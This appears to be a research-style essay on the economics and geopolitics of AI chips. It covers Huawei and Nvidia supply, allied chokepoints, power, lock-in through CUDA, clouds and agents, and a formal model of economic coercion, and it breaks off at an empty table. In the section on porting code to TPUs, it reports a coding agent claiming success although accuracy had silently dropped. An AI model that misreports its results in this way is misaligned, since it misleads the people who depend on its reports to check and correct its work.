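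Training models on Huawei's Ascend chips is harder. DeepSeek tried it and went back to Nvidia's chips after Huawei's engineers could not get the training to work. Since then Huawei has trained a 505-billion-parameter model on its own chips, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026). A team that included Huawei also used Ascend chips for the later stages of training DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to OODA Loop's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in major leap for China’s AI self-reliance*.

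But TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to use its next large batch, at least 160,000 of the 950DTs, only for running models. That order equals half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were also rushing to buy Ascend 950s in April, according to The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips*. Huawei's chips are now good enough that the biggest Chinese companies want them, and there are too few to meet demand.

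### An American hub with foreign parts

In 1968 the United States could restrict a European satellite with a letter from NASA, but to keep EUV machines out of China in 2019, it had to get the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling them.

RIETI's *AI Supply Chains* notes that no region has a complete semiconductor supply chain. The United States is strong in chip design, design software and some factory equipment, and Micron gives it a share of the HBM market. But EUV machines come from the Netherlands, most HBM comes from South Korea, and Taiwan makes virtually all leading AI chips, according to Lawfare. In January 2026, 94% of American imports of graphics processors came from Taiwan, according to the data firm Chmura. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* warns that a conflict there would threaten the future of the American AI industry.

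The United States also needed partners for Intelsat's ground stations, but France could refuse only a French station, and the rest of the system would have kept working. If Taiwan stopped making AI chips, nobody could replace most of them for years. The United States controlled the part of the satellite system that everyone needed, but several of its allies control such parts of AI chip production.

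This gives allies some say over American policy. Grunewald and Akula describe how Japan lobbied to keep CXMT off the main US trade blacklist. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, gets 45% of its revenue from China. The United States put CXMT on a narrower list, which bars only the defence department from dealing with it.

America's allies also depend on the United States and on one another. ASML bought the Californian company Cymer in 2013 for its EUV light source, and TSMC fills its factories with American, Dutch and Japanese machines. An ally that broke with Washington could therefore lose inputs it needs. Many of these assets are what Teece calls cospecialised, so each government can do serious damage to the others but would also suffer itself. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) concludes that only a coalition can match China's scale. That seems right, so American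 leverage lasts only as long as the coalition does.

Some inputs also come from China, including more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy and most of the rare earths, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

China would probably still suffer more from a general disruption. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes an October 2026 study that estimates China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The study uses input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. If a carmaker buys an electronic brake that contains a chip, the tables can show how a loss spreads from the chip supplier to the brake maker to the carmaker. Epoch AI applied this to a shock in Taiwan and to a break in trade between the two countries. China's large electronics industry may explain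 much of its greater exposure. However, the figure covers chips throughout the economy. The United States could lose more in AI, because about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is there and about 10% is in China.

### Electric power

China's position is stronger in electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States, and JPMorganChase lists its "vast energy infrastructure" among its advantages in AI. Power can partly make up for poor chips. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, Huawei's 910C does about half as much calculation per unit of electricity as Nvidia's B200, so a Chinese company that can get enough chips can do the same amount of computing with about twice the electricity.

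China has too few chips for its large electricity supply to matter much yet. If each of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make in 2026 draws 700 watts, as the 910C does, they will need about 1 gigawatt, not counting cooling and other equipment. China could supply many times that. Although Inner Mongolia has plentiful energy, Huawei's data centre there, at Horinger, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site.

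The United States could instead run short of power for its chips. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would need about 7 gigawatts at the 1,200 watts of a B300, and most of the world's AI chips go to American data centres. Local opposition makes those data centres harder to build. According to Huang's *The China Shock in the AI Era*, voters in ten states considered some forty measures to restrict data centres in November 2026, and 30 of them passed with more than 70% of the vote. If American companies run out of power connections, an extra connection will be worth more to them than an extra chip, and some of Nvidia's profit could move to whoever owns the connections. But companies can build data centres wherever there is power, including abroad, so a power connection is easier to replace than an EUV machine.

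### Do chips or models keep the profits?

Teece's theory implies that if rivals can easily copy AI models, the profits will go to the owners of whatever scarce thing every model needs. In 2026 that is compute. Nvidia's profit margin is very high, and SK Hynix's share price rose sevenfold between November 2022 and early 2026.

Open-weight models support this view because they give customers a cheap alternative to the best American models. In April 2026 DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million tokens (word fragments) written by V4-Pro, while OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25 (Fortune, 2026). In late November developers used 11.9 times as many tokens from Chinese models as from American ones on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that models would converge and that America's lasting advantage would be the number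 and quality of its chips. AI Futures Project agrees that compute is the deciding factor.

However, Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. OpenRouter's customers are developers who can easily switch to a cheaper model, so their choices are a poor guide to what large companies buy. The price per token may hardly matter for difficult work. If a task uses a million tokens, Anthropic's model costs about $22 more than DeepSeek's, which is worth paying if it saves a programmer an hour.

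OpenAI and Anthropic could raise prices in 2026 because demand was strong. Miller notes in *The chip war's next battleground* that Anthropic went public in November at a value of more than $1 trillion. Investors evidently do not expect all the profits to go to chipmakers. But a share price reflects hopes about future profits, and a lab can have enormous revenue and pay most of it to its compute suppliers.

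The two sides also disagree about whether clever methods can replace chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) suggests that China's chip shortage probably encouraged many of the innovations its developers have shared. Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?* argues that China narrowed the gap in AI performance by using its limited hardware more efficiently. This is good evidence that a lab can come close to the leaders with less compute, but weaker evidence that compute matters less to the leaders, who can use any published method on far more chips.

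Chinese developers have recently been about six months behind the best American models. A frontier lab can therefore charge a high price for a model nobody else can match for only about six months, and it needs more compute to build the next one. This favours chip suppliers as long as chips are scarce, although a lab with a longer lead could keep more of the money.

Open weights also do little to spread control of the hardware. Anyone can download a model, but serving it to millions of people takes many chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chip supply also limits DeepSeek. In April it expected to lower V4-Pro's price later in the year, once Huawei could make more Ascend 950s.

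## Switching costs and lock-in: when users stay although a rival is better

Customers may not move to a rival product, even when it is good and plentiful, because they have built too much around the one they have. Suppose a company could save $5 million a year by changing supplier and expects to need the service for three more years. If the move costs $20 million, the company should stay, because it would save only $15 million. If the move costs $4 million, switching leaves it $11 million better off. In general, switching is worthwhile when the yearly gain multiplied by the remaining years of use exceeds the switching cost. That cost can include rewriting software, retraining staff, copying data and paying off a contract.

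A locked-in customer would leave if switching were free, but to an outsider it looks the same as a customer that stays because it is satisfied. New customers' choices can help distinguish the two cases, since new customers have nothing to move. If they choose the rival while existing customers stay with the established supplier, switching costs may be why the existing customers stay. If new customers also choose the established supplier, it may simply be better.

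Switching costs limit how far a supplier can exploit its customers. If a rival is equally good but moving to it would cost a company $20 million, the supplier can charge that company up to about $6.7 million a year more than the rival over three years. If the move would cost $4 million, the limit is about $1.3 million a year. Buyers who foresee this want something in return, so suppliers often charge low prices at first and raise them once customers are locked in.

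Lock-in can also lower quality. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a company that buys an AI system and can monitor it for harm. The company benefits from evidence of harm only if it can threaten to leave or win compensation. This power shrinks to 1/(1 + s) of its full value, where s is the switching cost, so raising s from 1 to 9 cuts the company's power from a half to a tenth of its full value. The company then monitors less, and the supplier puts less effort into preventing harm. In a worked example, the supplier's effort falls from 0.33 to 0.23, while an effort of 0.60 would prevent all harm. The numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning applies to any supplier whose customers can't easily leave.

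### Can chance pick the winner?

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (W. Brian Arthur, 1989) shows how luck can decide which technology users end up with. In the model, two technologies, A and B, each become more useful as more people adopt them. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each buys whichever is better for them at that moment.

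Suppose some buyers prefer technology A and others prefer B. Each buyer gets a benefit of 10 from their favourite or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier buyer of the one they choose. While A and B have similar numbers of buyers, everyone picks their favourite. But once A is 21 buyers ahead, its lead gives each new buyer an extra 2.1, which is more than the 2 that those who prefer B lose by giving it up. From then on, every buyer chooses A.

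Until that point, each buyer moves the lead up or down by one, as if by a coin toss. The lead is certain to reach 21 in one direction eventually, which takes 441 buyers on average. If A gets 7 buyers ahead by luck, its chance of winning rises from one-half to two-thirds.

Technology A can win even if B would have become far more useful with wide adoption, because early buyers don't count the benefit their choice would bring to later ones. In one of Arthur's examples, American utilities settled on light-water nuclear reactors, which engineers had first developed for submarines, although many engineers thought gas-cooled reactors would have been better with equal development.

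The result depends on the benefits of adoption continuing to grow. If only the first 15 buyers of each technology made it more valuable, no lead could be worth more than 1.5, and B's fans would always choose B. Arthur's basic model also leaves out owners, who could cut prices or pay early users to choose their technology.

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David traced it to typewriter makers in the 1870s, who arranged the letters partly to stop the type bars from jamming (*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, 1985). Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought them because typists knew the layout. In the 1930s August Dvorak patented a layout that was supposed to be faster. Hardly anyone switched to it, although in US Navy experiments that David cited, the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten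 days of full-time work.

The switching rule makes this story hard to believe. An office that could recover its costs in ten days had good reason to retrain its own typists without waiting for anyone else. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found that the Navy study was badly designed and that Dvorak had probably been involved in it. In a more careful government test in 1956, typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the Dvorak keyboard as they had on QWERTY.

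Liebowitz and Margolis argued that there are few proven cases of lasting lock-in to an inferior technology. They count a case as a market failure only if people could have known at the time that an alternative was better and worth the cost of moving. By this strict standard, nothing has gone wrong when a company stays with its supplier because a $20 million move would save only $15 million. But the supplier can still charge the company more than a rival would, because leverage depends on what it costs to leave, whether or not another technology would have been better overall.

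### From sterling to the dollar

Economists long treated the move from sterling to the dollar as proof that an established currency is very hard to displace. On the usual account, sterling remained the leading international currency until after the Second World War, some seventy years after the American economy overtook the British one in the 1870s.

Eichengreen and the economic historian Marc Flandreau challenged this in *The Rise and Fall of the Dollar* (2009). They used archives to work out which currencies central banks had held between the wars, and found that the dollar first overtook sterling in the mid-1920s but fell behind again in the 1930s. *When Did the Dollar Overtake Sterling as the Leading International Currency?* (2014), by Livia Chiţu, Eichengreen and Arnaud Mehl, studied the currencies in which governments borrowed abroad and found that the dollar had overtaken sterling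 by 1929.

American banking law may also help explain the seventy-year delay. Until the Federal Reserve Act of 1913, national banks could not open branches abroad or deal in the bills that financed international trade, so merchants had little opportunity to use dollars, however large the American economy was. Once the law changed, the dollar caught up in little more than a decade.

The First World War helped the dollar by weakening British finance, so the dollar's rise does not show how quickly users would have moved in calmer times. But it is strong evidence that there is room for more than one leading currency. A central bank can hold both dollars and sterling, and can shift its reserves gradually without waiting for other central banks. The large sterling reserves of the late 1940s are weak evidence of loyalty, because Britain had restricted how holders could spend or convert much of that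 money.

### Why code is tied to Nvidia's chips

A program that depends on one company's chips is harder to move than a bank balance. Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 so that programmers could use its graphics chips for general calculation, and designed it only for its own chips. CUDA includes an extension of the C++ programming language, a compiler that turns code into instructions for the chip, and libraries of ready-made routines.

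Most AI researchers rarely write CUDA code. They describe a model in a toolkit such as PyTorch, which runs each operation on the chip through small programs called kernels. Their code can stay nearly the same on another company's chip, but only if someone has written the kernels for that chip.

Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) explains why kernels don't carry over between chips. A fast kernel divides its data into pieces that suit the chip's small, fast memory, which differs between Nvidia's chips, AMD's and Meta's own MTIA chips. A programmer therefore has to reorganise the calculation instead of just translating the code, which takes an expert two to eight weeks per kernel. Meta's advertising models use more than 200 operations to prepare their data. At that rate, supporting one new type of chip would take 8 to 31 years of expert work for these operations alone.

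One missing kernel can spoil a move to another chip, because the company then has to run that step on separate machines. When Meta moved one system's data preparation to separate machines, the time within which 99% of requests finished rose from 61 to 97 milliseconds.

Thirty-one years of work would cost about $15 million if an expert costs $500,000 a year. A company that spends $10 billion a year on chips, and could save 5% by buying another kind, would save $500 million a year, so switching would pay even if the job were ten times as large. A start-up that spends $10 million a year on chips would save only $500,000 a year and could not justify the work. Small users are therefore far more locked in to CUDA than the largest buyers are, unless someone else has already published the kernels those small users need.

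Staying with Nvidia also takes work. New generations of hardware arrive every 12 to 18 months, and programmers have to redesign many kernels to get the most out of them. Nvidia's Hopper chips, for example, introduced a new way to move blocks of data between memories. If a company has to rewrite its kernels anyway, switching to a rival may not take much more work than upgrading.

### Working without CUDA

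Google has shown that a frontier lab can do without CUDA. It designs its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), and the software for them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held computing power equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the world's total, and that TPUs supplied almost 4 million of those equivalents. Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon, and runs its Claude models on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia chips.

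Google spent years developing its chips and software together, while the other hyperscalers have bought most of their computing power from Nvidia. A new chip's software has to work reliably before its price matters. DeepSeek, for example, returned to Nvidia after it failed to train a model on Huawei's chips. So CUDA does not lock in everyone, but moving away from it has so far been easiest for companies with large engineering teams.

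Programmers are also writing code that is less tied to one chip. Triton, a language that OpenAI helped develop, compiles the same source code for Nvidia chips, AMD chips and Meta's own MTIA chips. Meta now has over 8,000 Triton kernels, more than it has in CUDA.

AI is reducing the work of writing kernels for a different chip. Meta's KernelEvolve system writes several versions of a kernel, checks that each gives the right answer, measures its speed and tries to improve the best ones. Meta tested it on 160 standard operations for each of three types of chip, and all 480 results were correct. The system also produces kernels for Meta's live advertising systems in hours instead of weeks. New or proprietary chips such as Meta's own MTIA were missing from the AI's training data, so Meta had to supply documentation.

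Moving a whole project is harder than writing one kernel. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Code agent to move ten published research projects from Nvidia chips to TPUs. Eight of the projects still met their original goal after the move. The agent's work cost $2 to $23 per project, and people had to step in 2.4 times on average.

However, 53 of the 70 attempts to run the code failed, and 26 of those failures produced no error message. In one of those 26, the agent reported success although accuracy had fallen from 86.53% to 84.89%. A software library was limiting the size of the training updates before averaging them across four chips, instead of afterwards.

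The projects were small, and Sun and colleagues had left out those they expected to be hardest to move. Moving also did not always save money, since a training run on TPUs cost from 0.47 to 3.6 times as much as on the Nvidia chip. Still, $23 is very little to pay for work that might have taken an engineer days. Translating code has become cheap, and most of the remaining cost is in checking the result. A lab about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run would want to check the code thoroughly, because an unnoticed error could waste all that money.

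### Contracts and data in the cloud

*Up the Stack* (Narayanan and Kapur, 2026) compares AI with six earlier industries that needed heavy investment in infrastructure, including railways, electricity and airlines. In most of them, competition or regulation left the builders with thin profits. The two exceptions were cloud computing and chip manufacturing. The paper attributes cloud providers' success partly to contracts with a minimum spend, charges for moving data out, and services that customers can't easily replace.

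Suppose a company promises a cloud provider $100 million a year for three years, and after one year a rival offers the same capacity for $70 million. The company still owes the first provider $200 million, so paying the rival another $140 million makes no sense unless it can resell its remaining capacity. This lock-in is very strong but ends with the contract. The contract can also help the customer, since a lab with a fixed price avoided the rise in chip rental prices in 2026.

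Charges for moving data usually matter less to a company leaving a cloud than to one using two clouds at once. At 5 cents a gigabyte, a company would pay $50,000 to move out a petabyte (a million gigabytes), and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dropped these charges in 2024 for customers who leave completely. At the same rate, a company that sends a petabyte from one cloud to another every week would pay $2.6 million a year.

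Cloud customers are most locked in when their systems depend on a provider's own software. A bank may keep its records in a cloud provider's proprietary database and use the provider's tools to control which employees can see them. To leave, it has to replace both while the business keeps running. A training run depends on far fewer such systems, which helps explain why frontier labs use several clouds. OpenAI, for example, rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist provider CoreWeave. When Anthropic moves work between Google and Amazon, it may also have to move it between Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so the costs of switching clouds and switching chips can overlap.

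The chip shortage of 2026 also made it hard to find another cloud provider with spare capacity, but more construction can end a shortage without users having to rewrite their code.

### How easily do users change models?

A program that uses an AI model usually sends text to the supplier's servers and gets text back. With a routing service such as OpenRouter, a developer can often switch models by editing one line of code. Besanson (2026) notes in *The Inference Bottleneck* that such services lower switching costs, although a product built around one model's special features remains harder to move to another model.

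Usage shifts quickly between AI models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of usage, and that none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year.

But a new model often takes its users from the same lab's previous one. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as usage of the new model rose, while competitors' models lost almost none. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that users see Anthropic's models as different from other labs'. It is also consistent with switching costs, since moving to a newer Claude model takes fewer adjustments than moving to another lab's.

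Their data on multi-homing come from companies that used Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of these companies still sent over 90% of their work to a single model, which looks more like experimenting with other models than relying on them. The figures are weak evidence about switching between labs, however, because Azure's customers mainly used OpenAI's models at the time.

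Open-weight models allow a cleaner comparison, because many hosts offer the same model. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a host cuts its price by 10%, its usage rises by only about 11%, much less than it would if customers chose on price alone. Some customers may not bother to move, but hosts also differ in speed and reliability. The estimate is based on day-to-day changes, so it misses customers who take months to react.

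### What the $25 billion measures

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that users could have saved about $25 billion in 2025 by choosing open models. Nagle and Yue collected daily prices and usage from OpenRouter between May and September. Closed models, whose developers keep the parameters secret, handled about 80% of the tokens and took about 96% of the revenue. The average price, weighted by usage, was $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open models.

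Nagle and Yue took each closed model in each week of the summer and looked for an open one that was cheaper and scored higher on a standard test. For example, the Chinese model Qwen 235B scored 75% on a test of graduate-level science, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost about eleven times as much. When they found one, they worked out what users would have saved by moving all their work to it. The median saving was 70.6% of everything users spent on OpenRouter. Applied to an estimated world market of $35.1 billion, that is a saving of $24.8 billion. Other ways of choosing the replacement and sizing the market give between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

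Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, uses the estimate as evidence that switching costs matter, but it is weak evidence. If switching costs were the whole explanation and users expected the savings to last two years, switching would have to cost them about $50 billion, more than they spent on the models in a year. If they expected a better closed model in six months, it would still have to cost over $12 billion. OpenRouter's customers are also among those who can switch models most easily.

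Nagle and Yue do not claim to have isolated switching costs. Tests may miss qualities that customers care about, such as reliability. Some customers distrust Chinese models or want a supplier they can sue. Others may not have noticed that something better exists. This seems likely to be part of the explanation, because some could have saved money just by moving to a newer closed model.

Usage has since shifted sharply towards open models. Taboga reports that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 to 23% in July. Yet usage of those models nearly tripled, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, while all other usage rose from 2.9 trillion to 44.8 trillion. Most of the change in share therefore came from new work going to other models rather than existing work leaving the four labs.

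We would expect this pattern if switching costs held existing users while newcomers chose freely, but also if customers kept difficult work on closed models and gave the growing volume of simpler work to cheap ones. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, finds such a division, with closed models used for more valuable tasks. The totals do not track individual customers, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

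Some customers do switch when the saving is large enough. Taboga cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

### Agents that accumulate context

A customer who uses a model only to answer separate questions loses little by changing supplier. An agent that has worked inside a company for a year may have built up a memory of past decisions, a searchable index of documents, permission to use internal systems, and instructions that employees have tuned to how it behaves. The underlying model may be easy to replace, but its replacement would have to start without all this.

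Narayanan and Kapur expect labs to build such ties deliberately, because selling model output alone will earn them little profit once compute is plentiful. They point to Claude Tag, a product Anthropic launched in June 2026 that works more like a colleague than a tool. A company that can't export what such an agent has learned is in effect locked in to it.

Common standards make switching easier. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives models a shared way to connect to tools and data, so a company need not rebuild every connection when it changes model. But *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that memory and document indexes stored with the supplier remain costly to export, so switching can become harder even as the price of tokens falls. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) makes a similar argument about personal assistants, where a user who leaves has to teach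 a new one their preferences from scratch. It suggests giving people a legal right to take their history with them.

These arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured how much stored context adds to switching costs. Attachment to a model is also easy to mistake for lock-in. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after users protested its removal. Many of them preferred it and would have kept it even with no switching costs.

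Catalini and colleagues argue that AI agents will remove most switching costs. They think companies stay with a bank, payroll system or customer database mainly because moving takes work. Someone has to transfer the records, reconnect other systems, and run the old and new versions side by side until the new one works. An agent can do these jobs, and people can check whether it succeeded. Agents can also keep accounts with several suppliers up to date at once, so a customer need not choose between them. The remaining switching costs come from context that a company cannot export and from other people who refuse to move.

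The experiments with chip code support the claim about labour, though they also show that checking can be expensive. Suppose the $20 million move described at the start consists of $16 million for labour and $4 million for checking. If agents do the labour for $1 million, the move costs $5 million, and the company switches because that is less than the $15 million it would save. But if the $16 million is the value of a memory that the old supplier will not release, the company stays, because leaving would cost more than $15 million even if labour and checking were free. Narayanan and Kapur expect that before experienced buyers sign, while suppliers are still competing for their business, they will insist on the right to export their data.

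## How much a hub can demand, and why using leverage erodes it

Switching costs, like the other three mechanisms, widen the gap between what users gain through a hub and what they could gain without it. A government that controls the hub can demand concessions worth up to that gap, but other governments can anticipate such demands and try to narrow the gap first. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model both the coercion and the defenses against it, and estimate how much power the United States and China have over other countries.

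The model has three stages. In the first, every government sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own firms and can't change them later. In the second, the government that controls the hub, called the hegemon, makes each foreign firm an offer. The firm keeps its access if it pays, changes its suppliers or makes some other concession, and loses access if it refuses. In the third, firms produce and sell.

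A firm accepts the hegemon's demand if V − T ≥ V°, where V is what the firm earns with access to the hub, T is the cost of the demand and V° is the firm's outside option, or what it would earn without access. The hegemon gains nothing by asking for less than the firm would give, so it sets T equal to V − V°. This leaves the firm with V°, however valuable the hub is. A government that wants to protect its firms therefore tries to raise V°, while the hegemon tries to widen the gap between V and V°.

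### Why a bigger hub leaves worse alternatives

The main example is a payment system. The hegemon's system becomes more useful as banks in any country adopt it, while a country's home system improves only as its own banks use it. Suppose a country's banks gain 100 a year through the hegemon's system. The home system would give them 70 if they all relied on it, but only 50 if they kept it as a little-used standby. Once they have moved to the hegemon's system, a cut-off would lose them 50 a year instead of 30.

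The hegemon can push this further by demanding that banks use less of their home system, or by selling its service cheaply so that foreign rivals stay small. In one version of the model, the hegemon sells its product below cost when it values a political concession more than the target minds making it. Nvidia's high prices have the opposite effect, because they give customers and rivals a reason to invest in other chips.

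Firms are easier to push away from an alternative than their government would be. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses the example of a small country whose firms buy network equipment from China's Huawei. Suppose American inputs are worth 40 to each firm. Huawei's equipment is worth 20, plus 0.3 for every percentage point of the industry that uses it, so it is worth 50 when everyone does. If Washington threatened to withhold American inputs unless firms gave up Huawei entirely, each firm would refuse, because it would lose 50 to save 40. But if Washington demands only a 70% cut, each firm would lose 35, so it agrees. Once all the firms have cut back, Huawei's equipment is worth only 29 to a firm that uses it fully, so each firm will give up the rest to keep its American inputs.

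The country's government would refuse, because it can see that each firm ends up losing 50 to save 40. But Washington may still prefer to threaten the government if another industry depends on American inputs and doesn't use Huawei. With 100 firms in the first industry, giving up Huawei costs the country 5,000 and losing American inputs costs it 4,000. If the second industry would lose another 3,000, refusal costs 7,000 in all, and the government gives way.

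### The cost of losing a supplier

Clayton and colleagues measure the gap using the bundle of similar products that a country imports from different suppliers. If w is the hub's share of the country's spending on the bundle, and s is the elasticity of substitution between suppliers, losing the hub's supply multiplies the price of the bundle by (1/(1 − w))^(1/(s − 1)).

The formula follows from a standard way of pricing imperfect substitutes. Each supplier adds a term to a sum, and its share of the sum equals its share of spending. The price of the bundle is that sum raised to the power 1/(1 − s). If the hub's term disappears, 1 − w of the sum remains, which gives the formula. The higher price is what the country would have to spend to get the same benefit from a worse selection, even if no supplier raises its price.

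For financial services, Clayton and colleagues use an elasticity of 1.78. Losing a hub with a 90% share then multiplies the price by about 19, and losing one with an 80% share by about 8. For other goods and services they use 6, which gives factors of only about 1.6 and 1.4. So when suppliers are hard to replace, a hub can lose much of its leverage while still holding most of the market.

Most countries also produce the same things at home, which reduces the loss. On average, countries spend about 5% of their input budgets on finance, and 17% of that goes abroad. If such a country loses a hub that supplies 90% of its foreign finance, the imported bundle costs 19 times as much. But because the country gets most of its financial services at home, their overall price rises by only 78%, and total input costs rise by about 3%. In the model, inputs take up 80% of revenue, so profits fall by about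 11%. If the hub supplied 80% of the country's foreign finance instead of 90%, profits would fall by about 7%. Profits are only about a fifth of national income in the model, so the 11% drop equals about 2% of income.

### American finance and Chinese manufacturing

The table gives some of Clayton and colleagues' estimates, which use 2019 data. Each figure is the loss of profits from a complete cut-off, in log points, which are close to percentages when small. The part due to finance is in brackets. The American coalition includes the euro area, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

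| Country cut off | By the United States alone | By the American coalition | By China alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mexico | 13.8 (3.8) | 25.7 (8.2) | 2.9 (0.1) |
| United Arab Emirates | 6.5 (4.6) | 37.2 (26.6) | 4.9 (1.1) |
| Vietnam | 1.4 (0.3) | 12.0 (1.4) | 6.8 (0.1) |
| Russia | 0.8 (0.3) | 7.9 (1.9) | 1.8 (0.1) |
| China | 0.6 (0.2) | 4.2 (0.6) | |

Clayton and colleagues conclude that American power relies on financial services and Chinese power on manufacturing. The claim about China is clearly supported, since finance adds almost nothing to China's power outside a few financial centres. But they slightly overstate the role of finance in American power. It contributes far more than its 5% share of spending would suggest, but it accounts for most of America's own power over only four of the 36 countries they list.

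Allies matter more than either sector. Acting alone, the United States could do less damage to China (0.6) than China could do to the United States (1.0), but with its coalition it could do nearly seven times as much.

A government can also threaten to cut off access to several things at once, such as dollars and semiconductors. In earlier work, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger identify these joint threats as the source of a hegemon's power, because a target that defies one demand loses many relationships.

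### Why other countries build alternatives

In the payment example, the banks keep only 50 once the hegemon has taken all it can. If their government bans the foreign system at the start, they all use the home system and keep 70. So the government bans the foreign system, even though it is worth 100, and the hegemon gets nothing. In the simplest version of the model, every country does this, and all of them end up worse off than if nobody had been able to coerce them.

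Bans also spread. Suppose the system is worth 100 to each country, the alternative at home is worth 70, and the hegemon asks for only 20. Each country keeps 80 and stays. But if each departure lowers the system's value to the remaining countries by 2, and six countries leave for reasons of their own, the system is worth 88 to the rest. They would keep 68, less than the 70 at home, so they leave too. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

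They regard a complete break as an extreme case, and in their general model countries only tend in that direction. A ban also makes sense only if it improves the home system. If that system were worth 70 no matter how few banks used it, the government would gain nothing by banning the foreign one.

Russia shows how a partial move away from a hub can reduce the hub's leverage. After the sanctions of 2014, Russia began to rely less on Western finance. In one dataset, the American coalition's share of Russia's imported financial services fell from about 93% to 84%, and Clayton and colleagues estimate that the coalition's financial power over Russia roughly halved. By their formula, the lower share alone would have cut that power by about a third. The rest of the fall came from Russia spending less on foreign finance overall. The data are poor, though, and another source shows the coalition's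 share barely falling.

### Why a hub might limit itself

If the hegemon in the payment example could promise never to take more than 20, the banks would keep 80 and their government would let them use the system. The hegemon would then get 20 instead of nothing. Any limit below 30 would work. Clayton and colleagues prove a similar result for a hegemon that promises to take only a small enough fraction of what each user earns. They suggest that American support for international organisations such as the World Trade Organization partly served this purpose, because rules that restrained the United States made other countries more willing to depend on it.

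But the promise is hardest to keep once it has worked. By then the home system has declined and is worth only 50, so the hegemon could take 50, and a leader who cares mainly about the next few years may be tempted to. The model assumes that the hegemon can bind itself but includes no mechanism for doing so. Other governments will want more than a statement of good intentions, such as votes or physical control over part of the system.

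Clayton and colleagues think weaker commitment to the old rules, under both Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, may help explain the recent rise in economic threats. If so, the theory predicts that governments will spend money to become less dependent, as many are now doing.

### How far to trust the numbers

The model allows only one country to make threats. This matters less when the alternative supplier is small. If a country gets 10% of its foreign financial services from China, losing them would raise the price of the whole bundle by only 14%, so China gains much less leverage than the United States loses. Two large hubs, by contrast, might compete by offering better terms, or each might demand that countries stop dealing with the other. Clayton and colleagues leave this case for later research.

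The estimates also describe the period after a cut-off when firms have had time to rearrange their purchases among existing suppliers, but nobody has had time to build new ones. The damage would probably be worse in the first few months, because other suppliers may have no spare capacity. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) models this shorter period by holding prices fixed. After several years the damage should be smaller, as it was for Europe once it had Ariane.

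The elasticities are the weakest part of the calculation. Clayton and colleagues compare two published sets of estimates, which give 1.37 and 9.93 for the industry that includes ships and aircraft. If a hub has a 90% share, a cut-off would multiply the price by about 500 under the first estimate but raise it by 29% under the second. The figure of 1.78 for finance combines 1.6 for financial services with 2.2 for insurance. If the true figure were 3, the factor of 19 would fall to about 3.

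The formula also gives strange results at the extremes. When calibrated for finance, it implies that a country which lost all foreign financial services would suffer an unlimited loss, however good its own banks were. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that letting the elasticity vary would make the model more realistic. Their finding that the last few percentage points of market share matter most seems more reliable than any single estimate.

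### What the formula implies for AI chips

One firm supplies about 86% of the world's AI chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints. A government's leverage over a particular country depends on the combined share of all the chips it can withhold from that country. For the United States, that share would usually be higher than 86%, since Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips. The table shows the factor by which the price of imported chips would rise if a country lost 75%, 86% or 95% of its supply.

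| Elasticity of substitution (s) | 75% share | 86% share | 95% share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
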